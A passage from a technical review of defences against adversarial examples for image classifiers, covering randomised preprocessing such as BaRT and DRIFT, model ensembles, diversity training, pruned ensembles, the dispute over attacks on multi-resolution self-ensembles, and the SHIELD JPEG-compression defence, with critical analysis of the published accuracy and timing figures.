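Choosing at random from infinitely many transformations can still give no protection. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. At a budget of 8/255, fifty steps of ordinary PGD, with one random rotation per step, had a 100% success rate on 1,000 ImageNet images. They also used ordinary PGD against the 2018 defence that resizes and pads images at random. The earlier EOT attack had used 30,000 gradient calculations to succeed every time, while ordinary PGD needed 200.

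### One slow filter in the chain

Each operation needs the output of the one before it, so their times add up:

T_pre = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ.

According to NVIDIA, several BaRT operations take a few hundred milliseconds per image. Adding 300 ms to a classifier that takes 5 ms on its own would bring the total to 305 ms, an overhead factor of 61.

Liu, DiValentin and colleagues timed a chain of three operations in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2024). They used CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels and ImageNet images of 299 by 299.

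| Operation | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer colour levels | 0.73 ms | 13.1 ms |
| JPEG | 1.69 ms | 79.5 ms |
| Swirl | 1.41 ms | 45.5 ms |
| All three | 3.83 ms | 138.2 ms |

JPEG accounts for 58% of the total time on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues report times that differ by a factor of six between operations, although they write that the time varies little. The totals match the sums of the three rows to the last published digit, so they were probably calculated by adding the rows, not by timing a whole chain of operations.

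Liu and colleagues' times look high. They are over a hundred times as long as Mukta and colleagues' figure for JPEG and several hundred times as long as their figure for reducing the colours. Differences in image size and software may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also say the time depends on the trained model, so their figures may include running the classifier.

A random chain also makes latency unpredictable. Suppose nine of the ten operations in a pool take 1 ms each and the tenth takes 80 ms. A chain of five different operations includes the slow one half the time, so half the images take 5 ms and half take 84 ms. The mean is 44.5 ms, but a system with a deadline has to allow for 84 ms. Replacing the slow operation with one that takes 2 ms cuts the longest chain to 6 ms, while speeding up any of the others saves at most 1 ms.

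Bunzel and Klause looked for replacements of this kind in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Image Preprocessing Defenses Under Runtime Constraints* (2024). They wrote software to time the operations used in earlier random defences, then added new operations for denoising, geometric changes, colour correction and morphology. A typical morphological operation replaces each pixel with the lightest or darkest one nearby. According to the paper's abstract, replacing the inefficient operations could improve runtime by 71.03% and raise both clean and adversarial accuracy by more than 14%.

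If 71.03% is the share of time saved, a chain of transformations that took 300 ms would take 87 ms. That is about 3.5 times faster, but still longer than the 33 ms between frames from a camera that records 30 a second. The abstract doesn't give the hardware or the times for individual operations, so we can't calculate the latency for a particular system. It also doesn't specify whether the 14% gain in accuracy is in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. An accuracy of 50% would rise to 64% in the first case and 57% in the second.

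The abstract also does not name the attack used to measure adversarial accuracy. This omission matters more than the ambiguous percentage, because the measured accuracy of a random chain can vary enormously between attacks.

### Three strong filters or five random ones

Liu and colleagues used their chains to detect adversarial examples by comparing the classifier's output on each image before and after the chain transforms it, as feature squeezing does. They therefore report detection rates, which are not comparable with robust accuracy.

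One study tested 33 operations singly, in pairs and in random chains of five. Against PGD on an ImageNet classifier, 9% of the combinations detected no adversarial examples and 32% detected fewer than half. Some of these failures had five or more operations, including one that combined JPEG compression, a disturbance of the image's frequencies, a colour shift, Gaussian noise and a reduction in colour levels. Several gentle operations together can leave a confident wrong label in place, so a detector that relies on the prediction changing misses the attack.

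The choice of operations mattered more than their number. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the most effective operations were a mean filter, a median filter, total variation denoising and a Wiener filter, which smooths an image according to its estimated noise.

| Pair of operations | Average detection rate, from worst pair to best |
|---|---|
| Two weak | 30% to 42% |
| One weak, one strong | 84% to 96% |
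| Two strong | 95% to 100% |

Liu and colleagues then built chains of three operations, chosen from these four filters and a random rescaling. They tested each chain against several versions of FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Of 70 results, 65 were 100% and the other five were between 96% and 98%. They report similar results on ImageNet and recommend three strong operations over BaRT's five random ones.

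Their evidence is weaker than these rates suggest, because they give no false alarm rate, and a detector that rejected every image would also detect every adversarial example. Applying three smoothing filters in a row removes a lot of detail from an image 32 pixels wide, and may well change the labels of clean images too. The samples also seem to have been tiny. Every detection rate published for the pairs matches a whole number of images out of 29, 33 or 37, and a perfect score on 33 images is compatible with a true rate of about 91%.

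Liu and colleagues found PGD more effective than BPDA. But BPDA takes the chain of filters into account and PGD ignores it, so BPDA should do at least as well, and their version of it was probably weak. An attacker can also plan for a short chain of known filters more easily than for a random one, and most smoothing filters have gradients the attacker can use.

### Less noise in the attacker's gradient

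Sitawarin and colleagues reduced BaRT's accuracy on Imagenette to 25.2% with an attack that used exact gradients where they existed. They also tested a version of BaRT without the operations that lack exact gradients, which left 21 of the 26 operations. Its accuracy under attack was 26.1%, so the five extra operations gave no measurable protection against a good attack.

BaRT's settings might still have been badly chosen, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the best random defence they could. They started with 33 operations and tuned how often and how strongly each one acted using Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to decide what to try next. On Imagenette, the standard EOT attack at 16/255 reduced accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, because the gradients differed so much between random draws that their average was still very noisy.

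They made three changes to the attack to reduce the effect of this noise. Standard EOT calculates the loss for each draw and then averages the losses. With the usual loss, draws on which the network is confident and correct contribute almost no gradient, while others contribute a lot. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the class scores over the draws and used

L = max F_j − F_y, with the maximum over all wrong labels j.

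Here F_j is the average score for label j and F_y is the average for the correct label. They also changed how the gradient is calculated inside the network. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, and they halved the part of the gradient that goes through the blocks. This made the gradients from different draws agree more closely. Finally, they added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next so that random errors tend to cancel. They combined six momentum terms that fade at different speeds.

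| Attack on the tuned defence | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| New loss and gradient calculation, no momentum | 51% |
| Momentum alone | 23% |
| All three changes | 6.3% |

On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the same changes lowered accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%, because the standard attack already worked fairly well there. Sitawarin and colleagues retrained the network on adversarial examples made through the random chains. Accuracy rose to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. They suspect the 50-step attack they used in training was too weak for the larger images.

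BaRT's supporters also argued that attacking it takes too much computation. NVIDIA reports that running all the attacks took almost a year of computing on one of its DGX servers, and compares this with cryptography, where a defence can succeed by making an attack computationally impractical. But that year covered a whole research project, and a real attacker may need only one image. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levels off. At ten draws per step, 1,000 steps would take 10,000 passes through the chain, or 50 minutes even at 300 ms per pass.

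Guesmi and Shafique also tested BaRT on ImageNet, with five operations and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They attacked four classifiers using BPDA combined with EOT. The classifiers' accuracy with BaRT was 5.2% to 11.2% under PGD and 0% to 9.4% under AutoAttack.

### Retraining removes the protection

Random operations make a classifier less accurate on clean images, and retraining it on transformed images recovers some of the loss. Gao and colleagues argue that this recovery also undoes the defence. They call a classifier F invariant to a set of operations if

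F(t(x)) = F(x) for every operation t and every image x.

The condition also covers attacked images. If it holds, an adversarial example that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one, so the operations give no protection.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with "images" that consist of a single number. Numbers in class A scatter around +1 and numbers in class B around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier answers A for positive numbers and B for negative ones. The defence adds a random number, with a mean of 1, before classification. Retraining then moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate. If the system also takes a majority vote over many draws, the randomness cancels out and the system gives the same answers as the original classifier.

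The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can move each number by 0.5 and a defence whose random number has a standard deviation of 1.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

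The last column shows what Gao and colleagues call "robust accuracy", which counts only numbers that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. By this measure the defence helps at first, then loses its advantage as clean accuracy recovers. They prove that robust accuracy and clean accuracy always move in opposite directions in this setting. But the defence never helps when all the numbers are counted. It lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%, and retraining and voting only restore the lost accuracy.

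A proof about single numbers may not hold for photographs, but Gao and colleagues also saw robustness fall when they retrained real image classifiers on the output of their defences. BaRT's designers retrained their classifier in this way. They found that averaging over thirteen draws restored the clean accuracy of the undefended network but did not improve accuracy under PGD. The averaging requires thirteen transformation chains and thirteen runs of the classifier for every image.

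Randomness may still help against an attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues say that it adds noise to the attacker's search, making it harder to succeed in few attempts. An attacker can avoid much of that noise by training a substitute network on the defended system's outputs and attacking the substitute. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences this way, including BaRT, on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. Seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

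### DRIFT and its four filters

Gao and colleagues do not reject randomness altogether. They suggest dividing a task into independent parts, so that a perturbation that defeats one part doesn't defeat the others. DRIFT, Guesmi and Shafique's defence, takes a similar approach by picking one of four small learned filters at random for each image. The filters should all lead to the same label on an ordinary image, but an attacker should need a different perturbation to defeat each filter.

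Each filter computes

f(x) = x + C₂(ReLU(C₁(x))).

C₁ is a layer of 3 by 3 filters that turns the three colour channels into 16, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and C₂ turns the 16 channels back into three. The two layers have only 864 weights between them, apart from small constant offsets. Training adjusts the filters and leaves the classifier unchanged. It has four aims:

- the classifier should label ordinary images correctly through every filter
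- the filters' own outputs should respond to changes in the image along different directions
- the classifier's scores should also respond along different directions from one filter to the next
- the classifier should label PGD examples correctly when the attacker made them without the filters

For the loss gradients gᵢ and gⱼ through two filters, Guesmi and Shafique measure agreement by the squared cosine of the angle between them:

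Γ = (gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖))².

Γ is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. According to the theory, a low Γ keeps an adversarial example made through one filter from working through another. With ResNet-v2, accuracy was between 57.7% and 65.6% when examples made through one filter were passed through the others.

However, an attacker can target all four filters at once. If the four gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, a small step along their sum raises the loss through every filter, at half the rate of the best step for any one of them. The disagreement between the filters therefore weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. The theory doesn't cover this attacker because it only bounds transfer from a single filter.

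Guesmi and Shafique claim a processing time of 0.4 ms and memory use of 0.03 GB per image. These figures almost certainly exclude the classifier, since ResNet50's parameters alone take about 0.1 GB in the usual format. With a classifier that takes 5 ms, the overhead factor would be 1.08. Guesmi and Shafique don't state the hardware or batch size, so 0.4 ms may be an average over a batch rather than the latency for a single image. The claim is still plausible, because one filter needs about 43 million multiplications for a 224 by 224 image, roughly 1% of what ResNet50 needs.

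Guesmi and Shafique attacked DRIFT with 40 steps at a budget of 4/255, averaging five gradients at each step.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 53.78% | 50.12% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 50.40% | 49.66% |
| DeiT-S (vision transformer) | 82.42% | 48.15% | 47.97% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 80.48% | 56.74% | 54.90% |

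The DRIFT paper emphasises higher figures, such as 60.19% for ResNet-v2, from a PGD attack that also used BPDA, replacing each filter's gradient with the identity. DRIFT's filters have exact gradients, so this substitution only discards information, and the lower figures are the right measure of the defence.

Even those are too high, as another of their experiments shows. They attacked ViT-B/16 again and averaged more gradients at each step.

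| Gradients per step | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.62% | 37.51% |
| 10 | 44.39% | 24.81% |
| 20 | 38.57% | 18.47% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 gradients per step. If the choice of filter is DRIFT's only random step, as the paper's description implies, an attacker can get the exact average gradient without sampling, by computing one gradient through each of the four filters. Five random draws take more computation and miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

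The training terms that push the filters' gradients apart raised ResNet-v2's accuracy under the adaptive PGD attack from 3.70% to 53.78%. These terms may make the system harder to fool, or they may make its average gradient harder to estimate. Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker used more gradients per step, which suggests that at least part of the gain comes from the difficulty of estimating the gradient.

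Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking. They confirmed that the gradients match small measured changes in the loss, and plotted the loss around an image to show that it is smooth. But the plot covers changes of at most 3/255 along each of two directions of length 1 in the space of all pixel values. An attack that changes every pixel value by 4/255 ends more than 300 times as far from the image as the plot's corners. The loss can be smooth within the plotted area and still mislead an attack that goes beyond it.

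Boytsov and colleagues broke their own denoiser defence by leaving the denoiser out of the gradient calculation. The same attack fails against DRIFT, with ResNet-v2 keeping 76.19% accuracy. However, DRIFT's training includes such attacks.

DRIFT's own designers ran all of these tests. The test set also seems small, since many of the percentages, including the 84.66% clean accuracy, match whole numbers of images out of 189. That would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points for results near 50%. A more thorough attack would take little compute. With 400 steps and all four gradients at each step, it would need 1,600 gradient calculations per image, or about four and a half hours for 1,000 images, assuming 10 ms per calculation.

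## What does running several models add?

BaRT and DRIFT vary the operations in front of a single network, whereas an ensemble uses several networks because a perturbation that fools one may not fool the others.

In majority voting, each network names one label and the label with the most votes wins. In averaging, the system takes the mean of the networks' probabilities for each label and picks the highest:

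𝓕(x) = (F¹(x) + F²(x) + … + Fᴷ(x)) / K.

Here K is the number of networks and Fᵏ(x) is the list of probabilities from network k. Suppose two networks give "stop sign" 0.6 and "speed limit" 0.4, while a third, which the attacker has fooled, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. A majority vote picks "stop sign" by two to one, but averaging picks "speed limit" by 0.58 to 0.42 because the fooled network's probabilities are more extreme. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that the problem is worse if the system averages raw scores, which have no upper limit. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) shows a handwritten digit on which a weighted average failed under FGSM, even though the attacker had targeted only one network.

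A vote among the networks has no useful gradient, because a small change to the image rarely changes any network's label. This does not protect the vote, since an attacker can compute gradients for the average of the networks' outputs and use the resulting image against the vote.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a perturbation fools each network with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A majority of three fails if two or three networks fail:

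3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

If each network fails on an image with probability 0.3 and the failures are independent, a majority vote fails with probability 0.216 for three networks and 0.163 for five. If the networks all fail on the same images, the probability stays at 0.3 however many there are. If they share their failures on half the images and fail independently on the rest, it is 0.258 for three networks and 0.232 for five. On a single processor, running three networks takes three times the computation of one, and running five takes five times.

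Voting only helps if each network is right more often than not.

| Chance of fooling one network | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 |

(These figures assume independent failures, and count a vote as lost whenever most networks are wrong. Wrong networks may disagree on the label, so a real system would do slightly better.)

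*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) found the same reversal in an experiment. It ran one network 50 times on each image, adding new random noise inside the network each time, and took the majority label. Against weak attacks, the vote was about 8% more accurate than a single run. Against strong attacks, it was less accurate than a single run, probably because most of the 50 runs were wrong.

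### One perturbation for every member

It is reasonable to assume that networks make accidental errors independently, but an attacker who has all the networks can choose a perturbation that works on all of them. The attacker adds up the networks' losses and runs PGD on the total. With K networks, each step takes K gradient calculations instead of one, so the attacker's work grows only as fast as the defender's.

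The linear classifier from the beginning shows the most an ensemble can gain from unrelated networks. It had 150,528 weights of +0.001 or −0.001 and a score of +2.0 for "stop sign", and a perturbation of 8/255 lowered that score by 4.72. An attacker could instead face three such classifiers whose weights have unrelated signs. For every pixel value, at least two of the three weights have the same sign, and the attacker changes the value in the direction that lowers those classifiers' scores. About three quarters of the changes then lower any one classifier's score and the rest raise it, so the total drop is half as large. All three scores fall by about 2.36, to about −0.36, and all three classifiers give the wrong label.

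The attacker needs to change each pixel value by 3.4 levels to fool one classifier, 6.8 levels to fool three and 9.0 levels to fool five. Running five classifiers therefore takes five times the computation but makes the required change less than three times as large. Real networks usually gain less, because they learn from the same photographs and respond to many of the same patterns.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured the effect using ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and attacked the whole group with the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The group resisted small perturbations better than a single network did. At the standard limit of 8/255, ten times the computation gave almost no benefit, because the group's accuracy was about 0% whether the system took the mean or the median of the scores.

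Networks that share a component are even easier to attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence that runs an encoder and two decoders repeatedly for every possible class, then passes the result to a detector. On CIFAR-10, all these networks received their input from the middle layer of one ordinary classifier. The attack altered each image until that layer's output resembled its output for an image of another class. It succeeded every time at 8/255, without using the later networks' gradients.

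### Weak defences combined

He and colleagues tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They looked at three combinations:

- feature squeezing with two filters, colour reduction and a median filter
- "specialists+1", which has one network for all ten digits and twenty specialists that each know only some of them, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack
- three detectors by different research groups, which raise an alarm if any one of them does

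For the specialists, the attacker picks a wrong label y* and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*).

The first part keeps the change small. J is a penalty that falls as the output of network j moves towards the label y*. The sum covers every network whose classes include that label, and c balances the two parts. The attacks on the other combinations also target all the components together.

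The attacks succeeded on every image in samples of up to 100. The table gives the average size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes.

| Combined defence | Images | Change needed without the combination | Change needed with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit colour and median filter | digits | 3.86 (1-bit colour alone) | 4.76 | +23.3% |
| 3-bit colour and median filter | CIFAR-10 | 0.945 (3-bit colour alone) | 0.601 | −36% |
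| Twenty specialists and a generalist | digits | 1.38 (one network) | 2.50 | +81.2% |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 (no detector) | 0.18 | about +60% |

The specialists require 21 networks instead of one, but the change needed to fool them is less than twice as large. The 60% increase for the three detectors is small in absolute terms, because a change of 0.18 spread over a CIFAR-10 image is typically less than one level per pixel value. The changes to the digits are much larger. A change of 4.76 moves a typical pixel by about 43 levels, although He and colleagues still describe the distortion as very small.

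The fall of 36% probably occurred because the attack on colour reduction alone missed the smallest successful changes. The rounding left that attack no gradient to follow. Adding a filter cannot have made the detector weaker, because an image that evades the combined detector must get nearly the same output with and without colour reduction, so it would usually defeat colour reduction alone too. The other percentages also depend on how well each attack's search worked.

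He et al. attribute the small gains to adversarial examples transferring between defences. Between 92% and 96% of the examples they made to evade one of the three detectors also evaded a detector based on the network's final hidden layer. Only 18% to 21% transferred in the opposite direction, but the joint attack still evaded all three detectors.

### Training networks to disagree

If shared weaknesses limit an ensemble, its designers could train the networks to have different ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely studied method called adaptive diversity promoting. (It is usually abbreviated to ADP, as is the unrelated adaptive denoising defence.) The method trains the networks to agree on the correct label but disagree about which wrong labels are plausible. An attack that pushes one network towards its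 second-ranked label should then affect the others less.

The method trains all the networks together and minimises

loss = −Σₖ log Fᵏ_y − α · H(𝓕) − β · log D.

The first term is the usual loss, which falls as each network gives the correct label y a higher probability. H(𝓕) is the entropy of the averaged probabilities,

H(𝓕) = −Σᵢ 𝓕ᵢ log 𝓕ᵢ,

which is large when the average spreads its probability over many labels. D measures diversity:

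D = det(MᵀM).

Each column of M holds one network's probabilities for the wrong labels, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. For two networks, the determinant D is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their columns. D is 0 if the columns are the same and 1 if they are perpendicular.

| Network A: cat, car, ship | Network B: cat, car, ship | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 |
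| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0.15, 0.15 | 1 |

D depends only on the proportions between the wrong labels, not on their total probability. Without the entropy term, the usual loss would push that total towards zero, and Pang and colleagues prove that every network would ideally give the correct label a probability of 1. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong labels, and the diversity term divides it among the networks.

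The paper's formulas give the ideal outcome for its main experiment, which uses three networks, ten classes, α = 2 and β = 0.5. Each network would assign a probability of about 0.59 to the correct label and about 0.14 to each of three wrong labels, with no wrong label shared between networks. The method is called adaptive because each network's three wrong labels can change from one image to the next.

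The experiment used three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, or roughly 2.6/255 and 5.1/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.01 | PGD at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 93.22% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| With entropy term only | 93.26% | 43.2% | 26.8% |
| With entropy and diversity terms | 93.44% | 48.4% | 30.4% |

At the larger budget, the entropy term alone accounts for 20 of the 24 percentage points gained, so the term designed to promote diversity adds relatively little. This doesn't rule out Pang and colleagues' explanation, because they found that the entropy term makes the networks more diverse on its own. With both terms, accuracy at 0.01 was lower with five networks (44.2%) than with three.

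The method slightly increased training time for five networks, from 204 to 227 seconds per pass through the data. At inference it requires the same computation as any other ensemble of that size.

The attack in this experiment was weak. It started from a random point and took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started on one side of its original value could not reach the limit on the other side. The gain was also much smaller for networks that already had some resistance. When Pang and colleagues combined their method with adversarial training, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.02 rose from 32.8% to 36.2%.

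Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, conclude that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They build diversity into the task by giving each class a code, such as a row of ones and zeros, and training the networks to predict different parts of it. The system then picks the class whose code is closest to their combined output. This method resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles did, and a form of adversarial training designed for it improved its resistance further.

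### Compact members made from one network

Most ensembles multiply the computation because every member is a full network. In *Two is Better than One*, Jung and Song (2025) avoid this with Efficient Ensemble Defense, which makes smaller copies of one adversarially trained network by pruning, or removing the weights that seem to matter least.

Different measures of a weight's importance remove different weights. Jung and Song use four measures and prune with each on three different selections of the training data, which gives twelve small networks. They then look for the smallest team with a high diversity score,

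RD = 1 − p_two / p_one.

Here p_one is the probability that an attack fools a randomly chosen member, and p_two is the probability that it fools two randomly chosen members at once. If each member failed half the time, independently of the others, p_two would be 0.25 and the score would be 0.5. Jung and Song require a score of 0.7, which would mean that members that fail half the time fail together less often than by chance. An attack on all members at once would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the score probably reflects attacks on individual members.

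Further training makes the ensemble more accurate and keeps its weights sparse. At inference, the system runs the models one at a time and averages their outputs. After each model, it checks how much the average has changed and the confidence of the averaged prediction, and stops when running another model seems unnecessary.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the weights removed. The HARP method produces a single pruned network. The attacks are twenty-step PGD and AutoAttack, both at 8/255.

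| System | Weights | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, adversarially trained | 11.2 million | 87.05% | 56.14% | 48.02% | 1.00× |
| HARP | 2.2 million | 83.84% | 52.56% | 45.36% | 1.81× |
| Efficient Ensemble Defense | 2.2 million | 86.13% | 55.71% | 48.13% | 1.86× |

A speed of 1.86× means the ensemble takes 54% of the original network's time. Jung and Song measured speed on an Nvidia RTX A6000 but give only ratios, not milliseconds. On ImageNet, using ResNet50 with 90% of the weights removed, the ensemble ran 2.84 times as fast as the original and had 26.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.79% for the original.

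The ensemble's robustness comes almost entirely from the adversarial training of the original network, which already had 48.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. Combining several pruned copies mainly recovers what pruning takes away, which is useful on a small device.

Stopping early adds little speed at this size. Without it, the ensemble is still 1.80 times as fast as the original. Early stopping matters more when only half the weights are removed, where the ensemble is 1.64 times as fast with it and 1.27 times without. With early stopping, the running time also varies between images, and an attacker might choose perturbations that prevent the system from stopping early. A system with a deadline would therefore have to allow enough time to run every member.

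Some of the published figures look like copying errors. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the accuracies with 50% and 80% of the weights removed are identical to two decimal places, both on clean images and under all four attacks. For CIFAR-10 with half the weights removed, the paper gives clean accuracy as 88.07% in one place and 86.15% in another. These discrepancies don't affect the CIFAR-10 results in the table, but they are a reason to repeat the experiments independently.

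### A single network as its own ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, which Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated, gets several predictions from one network. It makes four versions of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and adds noise, a small shift and slight changes of contrast and colour to each. It then enlarges them to the same size and stacks them into a single input with twelve colour channels instead of three. The network learns to classify the whole stack.

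The defence also takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the final layer leaves the predictions from most earlier layers correct, and that an attack on an early layer has little effect on later ones. They therefore train a small linear classifier on each layer's output and use these classifiers as an ensemble.

To combine the predictions, they use a rule called CrossMax. It has three steps:

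1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
2. From each label's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that label.
3. Take the median for each label and choose the label with the highest result. (For layers of one network, the rule takes the third-highest score instead of the median.)

Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three members into giving "cat" a very high score.

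| | Dog | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, raw scores | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Member 2, raw scores | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Member 3, raw scores | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Plain average | 3.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Member 1 after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Member 2 after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Member 3 after steps 1 and 2 | −20 | 0 | −17 |
| CrossMax result | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average gives "cat", while CrossMax gives "dog". A majority vote would also have given "dog", so the example shows only that CrossMax protects against one extreme member. CrossMax does not help if the attacker moderately shifts the outputs of most members.

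The extra predictions add little computation because all of them come from one pass through the network. But the best results came from three such self-ensembles, which need three passes. They were built on ResNet152, a much larger network than ResNet50. Together they reached 90.20% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their accuracy under attack was 48.16%, compared with 42.67% for the best model then on the RobustBench leaderboard. Light adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100.

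These results are less certain than they appeared. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, which gives a margin of error of almost eight percentage points. The results also include lower accuracies after AutoAttack's separate stages, down to 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The headline figure seems to come from feeding the finished adversarial images back to the network, which draws new noise and classifies some of them correctly again. Either measure is defensible for a random classifier, but the lower one would have put the defence behind the leader.

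### The dispute over the attack code

Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation, first titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), appeared to break the defence almost completely. Fort's *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) documented a bug in the attack code that let perturbations exceed the budget of 8/255. When he ran the code, the maximum change was 8/255 after the first round, 15.8/255 after the second and 23.6/255 after the third. With the default twenty rounds, it could reach 160/255, twenty times the budget. The example he printed reached 83/255, about ten times the budget. Zhang agreed with Fort's assessment in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the re-evaluation's senior author, publicly called the bug an unfortunate mistake.

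Correcting the bug raised the defence's measured accuracy, but not to the level that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed.

| Evaluation at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected adaptive attack | about 11% | 13.6% |
| Fort, adaptive attack within the budget | not given | over 20% |

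The last two rows describe different systems. Fort says that Zhang and colleagues attacked a quick public demonstration of the defence, while he attacked a stronger version that used all 54 layers of ResNet152. He calls his figure preliminary, and a stronger attack could lower it. Both sides' adaptive attacks cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 far below 48%, and they disagree mainly about how much accuracy remains.

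Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the classifier, arguing that the network is right to change its label if a perturbation changes what people see. In a November 2024 lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the network, "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for one of the sea.

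The argument is somewhat plausible for images 32 pixels wide, where a smooth change of 8/255 can alter a large part of a blurry scene. But two selected images and a short list of labels are weak evidence for it. The figure would rise from 13.6% to the claimed 48% only if people agreed with the network's new label on about 34 of every 100 test images. A proper test would show many attacked and unaltered images to people who do not know which are which.

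### Switching networks after an attack

A system can also keep several networks but run only one at a time. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study large collections of models that are almost equally accurate but make their decisions differently. When an operator discovers an attack on the current model, they can switch to another that resists it, without retraining. Since each input goes through only one model, the time per input does not grow with the size of the collection.

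The operator has to notice an attack before replacing the model, which may be too late for images that have already been mislabelled. Publishing more of the models also reveals more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues worked mainly with decision trees and linear models, and some small neural networks. Image classifiers may offer less choice of replacement, since most adversarial examples in the medical-image tests transferred between networks of similar design. A replacement would have to differ from the original much more than a second copy trained on the same pictures does.

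## What happens when compression and an ensemble are combined?

Compression can weaken a perturbation before the image reaches any network, and a vote can overrule a network that the remaining perturbation still fools. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *Shield*, combined the two in a defence for ImageNet classifiers, which they proposed for systems that need an answer at once, such as self-driving cars. SHIELD has three parts:

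1. The system divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each block at a JPEG quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, drawn at random.
2. The classifiers are four copies of a ResNet-50 that had learned from ordinary photographs. Das and colleagues retrained each copy on images compressed at one of the four qualities, which they call "vaccination".
3. The four networks classify the compressed image and take a majority vote.

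Stronger compression removes more of a perturbation but also more of the picture, and retraining helps the networks classify the degraded images. Randomizing the JPEG quality setting is meant to stop an attacker from predicting how JPEG will round each block.

### Accuracy against attackers who ignore the defence

Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They computed four attacks on the original network, which had no compression or retraining. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the network, while FGSM and its iterated version can change each pixel value by at most 4/255.

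| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 9.78% | 10.29% | 18.40% | 7.49% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.88% | 71.85% | 59.29% | 65.63% |
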